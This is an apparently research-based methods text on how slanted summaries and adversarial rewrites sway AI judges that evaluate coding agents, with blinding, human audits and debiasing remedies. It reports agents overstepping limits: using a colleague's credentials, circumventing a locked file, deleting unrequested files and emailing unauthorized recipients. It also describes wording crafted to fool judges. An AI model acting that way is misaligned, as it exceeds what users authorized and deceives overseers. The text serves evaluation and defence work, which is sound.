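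Code is easier to disguise safely than prose because running a program shows whether its behavior has changed. Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle programs, ran the original and new versions on the same test cases, and discarded the 2% whose output differed. When its own code was restyled, Llama 3.3 70B correctly preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo's working program to its own faulty one in 54.5% of cases, up from 22.7%. No comparable test can show that two paragraphs will give a reader the same impression.

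Evaluators can often avoid disguising the text. They can leave it unchanged, delete names, dates, earlier scores and consequences from the prompt, and use a judge that isn't one of the models under test. Using an outside judge removes the direct conflict of interest, as does using different models to write and grade a test, but the judge may still favor a model from its own family.

Blinding the judge doesn't remove framing already in the text. A judge that doesn't know who wrote a summary still reads the phrase "cleaned up unused files" in it. Blinding also makes the evaluation look more rigorous, so a reader may be less likely to ask where the wording came from.

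### Blind checks by people

Evaluators can also check an AI judge by having a person judge the same cases before seeing its verdicts. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes such a check in detail. Each audit starts from a real session between a person and a coding agent, cut off partway through. An auditor model continues the session by playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's actions. An AI judge then decides whether the agent under test did more than the user had authorized.

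The study used three scenarios, each with its own judge. In one, the agent's password or access token stops working, and the agent can access a colleague's. In another, the agent has to change a locked file. In the third, the user only asks questions, and the judge checks whether the agent changed any files without being asked.

A human annotator checked ten audits for each judge: four where the judge had found the behavior, three where it hadn't, and three borderline cases. The annotator saw the judge's scoring rules and the conversation as the agent had seen it, but not the judge's verdict or the agent's name. For the locked file, Lim and Neo also didn't tell the annotator whether the project's instructions had explicitly prohibited editing it. That is reasonable because this judge only had to decide whether the agent tried to get around the lock. To judge whether the agent disobeyed an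 instruction, the annotator would have needed to see the instruction.

The annotator could also answer "can't tell", and did so for two of the locked-file audits. The annotator and the judge agreed on the other eight and on all ten audits about the colleague's credentials. These samples are small. Even if they were simple random samples, ten agreements out of ten would be compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 69%.

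On the question-only scenario, the judge and the annotator agreed on seven of ten cases. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documents, not the program's behavior. The annotator didn't count these changes, but the scoring rules covered any editing, creating or deleting of files. Lim and Neo concluded that the annotator had misread the rules, so they kept the judge's verdicts.

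They are right about the wording of the rules, but the choice affects the results. After weighting the sample to represent all audits, they estimate that the annotator would have upheld only 55% of the judge's positive verdicts in this scenario. The judge found the behavior in 31 of 100 audits of Kimi K3, about twice as many as for the next model. A reader who takes that figure as the rate of unwanted changes to working code could be seriously misled.

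The annotator read the conversations rather than summaries of them, so this check could have exposed a misleading summary if the judge had relied on one. An annotator who had seen the judge's verdict might have accepted the edits to comments, so withholding it also mattered. But the blinding ended when Lim and Neo reviewed the disagreements and decided who was right. A second annotator, working blind from clearer rules, could show whether people apply the strict definition consistently.

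## Testing evaluations with opposed and adversarial rewrites

Blinding leaves the wording of a summary in place, so an evaluator needs another way to test whether that wording affects the verdict. One way is an *adversarial rewrite*, which keeps the facts of a text but deliberately slants its wording. With two *opposed rewrites* of each item, one favorable and one unfavorable, the evaluator can measure how much framing alone changes the verdict.

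### From a list of facts to a gap in verdicts

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the facts in the source text that bear on the verdict.
2. Have a model write a favorable and an unfavorable version of about the same length, each with every fact on the list and no others.
3. Check both versions against the list, and repair or discard any pair that fails.
4. Give the judge each version in a separate session with the same prompt, and repeat some sessions to measure random variation.
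5. Count the verdicts that differ and compare the two pass rates.

For the agent that deleted 40 files, the list might have four facts: the agent finished the reorganization, it deleted 40 files, nothing in the project used them, and nobody had asked for the deletions. The summaries "cleaned up unused files" and "deleted files without permission" fail the check, because each omits a fact that the other includes. A better pair would be:

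- *Favorable:* "The agent finished the reorganization and, on its own initiative, cleared out 40 files that nothing in the project used."
- *Unfavorable:* "The agent deleted 40 files that nobody had asked it to touch, though nothing in the project used them, while finishing the reorganization."

Suppose the evaluator tests pairs like this for 400 logs from one agent. The judge passes 272 of the favorable versions (68%) and 220 of the unfavorable ones (55%). If the company requires a pass rate of 50%, the agent meets it under either wording, but if it requires 60%, the result depends on the rewriter's wording. The gap of 52 passes might consist of 60 logs that pass only in the favorable version and 8 that pass only in the unfavorable one. Repeated sessions help show whether those 8 are random variation or cases where praise made the judge more likely to fail the log.

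The range from 55% to 68% applies only to slants of this strength, so the evaluator also has to run the real summarizer and compare its pass rate with that range. The test doesn't cover omissions, since both versions contain every fact.

It is hard to write a slanted version of a text without changing the facts. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) sensibly requires the rewriting model to keep the claim the same, to add or remove no factual content, and not to move the claim to a different time. But one of its framings attributes the claim to an unnamed expert, and another adds that most people agree. Both additions are factual claims, and a judge could reasonably give them some weight.

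### How two benchmarks slant the answers

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for wording that misleads a judge. Given pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, a teacher model rewrote the worse answer to exploit one of seven known biases, such as a preference for long answers, while trying to preserve its content. When the judge chose the worse answer, it had to explain why, and the teacher model searched the explanations for new biases. The team then tested each candidate bias on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct labels, and kept it if the judge's error rate rose.

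Across seven small open models, the rewrites raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points, with increases ranging from 4.5 to 10.8 points. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team used the same questions to select the biases and to calculate the average. It kept any bias that raised errors at all, so a bias with no real effect could have been kept by chance and added to the average.

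Length also explains much of the effect. On a second benchmark, the rewrites raised the error rates of a Llama and a Mistral judge by about 21 points on average. When the team cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length, the increase was 2.2 points. Cutting off the end of an answer can make it worse, so the effect of wording may be larger than 2.2 points. Still, the result is a good reason to match the lengths of opposed rewrites.

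The team also built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, from 6,200 rewritten pairs. The team kept only the pairs that the model Qwen3 32B misjudged whichever response came first, and people then removed faulty ones, leaving 1,178. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of these, and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 on 20.4%. The benchmark is useful for comparing how judges handle difficult cases, but it can't measure how often a judge errs in normal use, because it includes only pairs that Qwen3 32B had already misjudged.

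*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses *counterfactual rewriting*, which removes a superficial feature from the better answer in a pair and adds it to the worse one. To test the effect of confident wording, for example, the rewrite might add "undoubtedly" to the worse answer and remove any such phrases from the better one. The benchmark tests seven of its 12 biases this way. For four of those seven, the table shows the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite.

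| Judge | Confident wording | Emotional tone | Attractive formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 5.5% | 22.1% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 6.7% | 17.6% | 22.5% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 8.3% | 13.7% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.7% | 10.6% | 22.4% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 22.3% | 41.1% | 66.0% |

Confidence and emotional tone are the biases most like the slant a summarizer might add, and the stronger judges in the table resisted them fairly well. These rates overstate the directional effect because they ignore verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Over all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, a net accuracy loss of about 2 percentage points over 4,504 cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and gained 118, a net loss of about 22 points.

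### Who checks that the facts survived

The check in step 3 is the weak point of these tests. A large evaluation produces too many rewrites for people to read, so another model usually checks them, and it may miss the same changes that the rewriting model missed.

A model used to check rewrites can also discard good test items. Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 answer pairs for each bias, had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite them, and kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked the answer that people had originally preferred. This removed between 21% and 42% of the pairs, depending on the bias. Some of the discarded rewrites had changed which answer was better. In other cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro may have disagreed with the human label even before the rewrite, or the slant may have misled it. Discarding the pairs that misled it makes the test easier, because those pairs are the most likely to expose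 a weak judge.

Agreement between two checking models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models that accept most answers will often agree by chance. For a separate set of training examples, GPT-4o both wrote the slanted answers and checked them, rejecting 11.9%. A Qwen model repeated the check and agreed with GPT-4o on 83.7% of cases, which Zhou and colleagues took as evidence that GPT-4o wasn't simply approving its own work. But if Qwen also rejected 11.9%, the two would agree about 79% of the time even if their decisions were unrelated (0.881² + 0.119²).

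Their human check is stronger evidence. Two doctoral students independently examined 100 of the Gemini rewrites that had passed the filter. They checked whether each rewrite had added the intended feature while staying faithful to the original, and whether the better answer was still better ignoring that feature. The feature was present in 95 cases, and the better answer was still better in 97. For a simple random sample, 97 out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate between about 91% and 99%. Rewrites that added attractive formatting had the lowest rate, with the better answer still better in 14 of 16 cases. In one case that the model filter caught, a rewrite meant only to improve the formatting had turned a poor answer into a useful guide to debating.

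The hardest items need the most checking, because selecting for a judge's mistakes also selects for faulty rewrites. If a rewrite accidentally corrects a wrong answer, a judge that picks it appears to have made a mistake. A model check of the BiasScope rewrites found that the share of "wrong" answers matching the right one had risen only from 6.6% to 8.5%. But when people later checked the 1,341 pairs that Qwen3 32B had been marked wrong on, they removed 163, or 12%, because both answers reached the same result.

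An evaluator with limited time should have people check every pair of rewrites that received different verdicts, along with a random sample of the rest. Comparing each version with the fact list is safer than asking whether the two "mean the same", because framing affects human readers too. People can also notice implications that the list misses. For example, "without permission" may suggest that the agent needed permission, while "nobody had asked" does not.

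### Why paired prompts miss a slanted summary

Reversing the judge's question with paired prompts is much cheaper than writing opposed rewrites, because it needs only one extra question per item and no new version of the material. A model can write the reversed question, as in the prompt that Lim and colleagues used to flip a yes-or-no question while preserving its topic and core meaning. Because even strong judges sometimes contradict themselves when a question is reversed, the check is worth running routinely. But it can't detect a slant in the summary, as the deleted files show:

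| Summary the judge reads | "Did the agent act outside its instructions?" | "Did the agent stay within its instructions?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Cleaned up unused files" | No | Yes |
| "Deleted files without permission" | Yes | No |

Each row is perfectly consistent because the judge reads the same summary both times. The judge passes the check with either summary, even though the two rows have opposite verdicts.

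Adding more prompt variants doesn't remove this limit. *SyPS* (2026), a benchmark for *sycophancy* (a model's tendency to agree with the user), presents each item with eight prompts. They include a neutral prompt, one that mentions that some people think the user is wrong, and one that asks for an independent judgment. These variants can expose a judge that follows the user's opinion, but they all use the same description of the case.

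### Telling the judge to ignore framing

The simplest remedy is an instruction to disregard slanted wording. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested something similar with six models. They added a remark such as "It is certainly the case" or its opposite to a debate question, then measured how the remark changed the answers:

*S* = log₁₀(share of "yes" answers when nudged towards yes / share of "yes" answers when nudged towards no)

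A score of 0 means the remark had no effect on this ratio, and a score of 1 means the model answered yes ten times as often when nudged towards yes.

Telling the models "Do not be sycophantic" and not to let the user's premise influence them helped some models, but it made Llama 4 Scout agree with the user more and made Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to resist, disagree more. The instruction helped least when the user sounded most certain, which is when the models were most sycophantic.

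A longer prompt worked better. It had the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, then what it would answer if it ignored the user, and then give its final answer. With ten worked examples of this reasoning, Llama's score for moderately confident remarks fell from 0.97 to 0.07, or from roughly nine times as many "yes" answers to 1.2 times as many. For the most confident remarks, Claude Haiku over-corrected, scoring −0.37, while Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37.

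Some of the improvement may come just from letting the models reason, because the models with the simple instruction had to answer in one word. The remarks were also separate sentences, so a model could ignore them without losing any evidence. A judge can't ignore "cleaned up" in the same way, because the phrase is part of its only account of what happened. An evaluator could ask the judge to imagine the same facts in harsher words, but this experiment doesn't show whether that would work.

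One result supports asking the judge neutral questions instead of giving it leading statements. In a task where models chose the better of two answers, telling Llama to consider that the answer was "certainly A" produced a score of 1.83. Rephrasing this as a question, "Isn't it certainly A?", lowered the score to 0.02.

### Changing how the judge works

Soumik's comparison of bias-reduction strategies shows that a judge can agree with people more while keeping a particular bias. He measured style bias as the share of cases where a judge preferred formatted text minus the share where it preferred plain prose. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this bias from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a large bias remained. The combined strategy that most improved Claude's agreement with people also raised its style bias slightly, to 0.73, which measuring agreement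 alone would not have shown.

A strategy that helps on one kind of material can hurt on another. One strategy is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and call a tie if the verdicts differ. This lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points for three judges on adversarial pairs where one answer was clearly better, because it replaced some correct verdicts with ties. These results concern headings and bullet points rather than loaded words, so evaluators would still need opposed rewrites to test whether any of the strategies reduces the effect of framing.

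Training the judge on slanted examples is more promising. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B this way, and the share of correct verdicts it lost to bias fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the slanted examples reduced the share only to 20.7%. Including the slanted examples slightly lowered performance on four general tests of judging.

The judge may have learned a shortcut. After training, it was more accurate on the slanted pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%), though before training the reverse was true. In most of the slanted pairs, the added feature marks the worse answer, so a judge can do well by distrusting confident or attractive text. Such a judge might underrate an agent whose good work gets an enthusiastic summary. Training and testing on slants in both directions would make this shortcut useless.

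### Rewriting the material into neutral language

Another remedy is to remove the slant before the judge reads the text. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) developed an early version for loaded prompts in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*. A model first extracts the question and the unbiased part of the prompt, then answers using only that extract. In one example, a user asked which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and suggested Johnny Depp. Llama 2 70B agreed with the user, but correctly answered Keanu Reeves when it first removed the suggestion.

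Adding opinions to 200 trivia questions lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 62.8%. The method raised it to 80.3%, recovering about 90% of the loss. The model also stopped benefiting when the user suggested the right answer, because it ignored all suggestions.

The method suits prompts in which the opinion is a separate sentence. It is riskier for a summary, where the slant may be in a verb or in the choice of facts. A neutralizing model could change "cleaned up" to "deleted", but it couldn't restore a fact that the summary left out, and it could remove one that sounded like criticism. Weston and Sukhbaatar warn that their method can discard something important. They describe a variant that keeps the original beside the neutral version, but note that the original wording can then influence the answer again.

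A neutralizer is also a rewriter, so it needs the same tests as the first one. The newer prompt that Bhalla and Gligorić tested avoids this problem by leaving the text alone and having the model reason through the opposite suggestion. Evaluators who use a neutralizer can run it on both versions of an opposed pair. If it works, the gap between the verdicts should shrink and their accuracy shouldn't fall.

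### Returning the judge to the source text

Giving the judge the source text instead of a summary removes the rewriter's effect. This costs more, so an evaluator can use the source text only for a random sample and for items that get different verdicts under the opposed rewrites.

But a judge with all the evidence can still get the verdict wrong. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 300 tasks, some of which prohibited particular actions, such as emailing an unauthorized recipient or deleting a scheduled job that the request didn't cover. Simple programs compared the agents' recorded actions with these prohibitions and found 27 safety violations by five models. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, missed 12 of the 27, even though it was given the full transcript of each run and the code that defined the scoring rules.

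Next, the team also gave the judge the complete audit logs, in which the email service and other tools had recorded every request they received. The judge still missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms in 50 clean cases, up from none. Two people who didn't know which system had flagged each case reviewed the 12 disputed violations, and the final human verdict agreed with the programs every time. In a larger comparison covering 14 agent models, the judge saw only transcripts and missed 37 of 96 violations.

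This experiment shows that extra records didn't help one fairly small judge apply rules it already had. It doesn't compare summaries with source texts, because the judge had the full transcript from the start. The comparison also favors the programs, since it counts only violations that they had found. The programs check 125 rules that people wrote for 86 of the tasks, so they miss any action those rules don't prohibit.

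For the 40 deleted files, the evaluator could list in advance which files the agent may delete, then have a program compare every deletion in the log with the list. The result would not depend on how a summary described the deletions. Carelessness is harder to define with a rule, so judging it still requires a person or an AI judge, preferably one that reads the relevant part of the log.

### What an evaluator should publish

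Readers can't look for framing that came through a rewriter if they don't know one was used. An evaluator should publish the rewriter's name and version, its full prompt and settings, the source texts next to the rewritten ones, and the judge's verdicts on a sample of both. If the evaluator tested opposed rewrites, the report should also include those texts, the size of the gap in results, who checked the facts, and how many pairs they discarded.

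Ye and colleagues come close to this standard, though their benchmark has no separate rewriting step. They released their task definitions, scoring code, test files and the software that runs the agents, and their system stores the evidence behind each scored criterion. Evaluators who work with private conversations can't publish everything, but they can let an outside auditor read the source texts and then publish the two sets of verdicts without the texts.

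The sample has to be large enough to detect a realistic shift. In the earlier comparison of verdicts on 400 source texts and their summaries, a 3-point rise in the pass rate was just large enough to distinguish from chance. With only 100 items and the same rates of change, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 5 points to either side, so the same rise could be due to chance. The evaluator should draw the sample at random before seeing any verdicts, because hand-picked examples could be as selective as a slanted summary.
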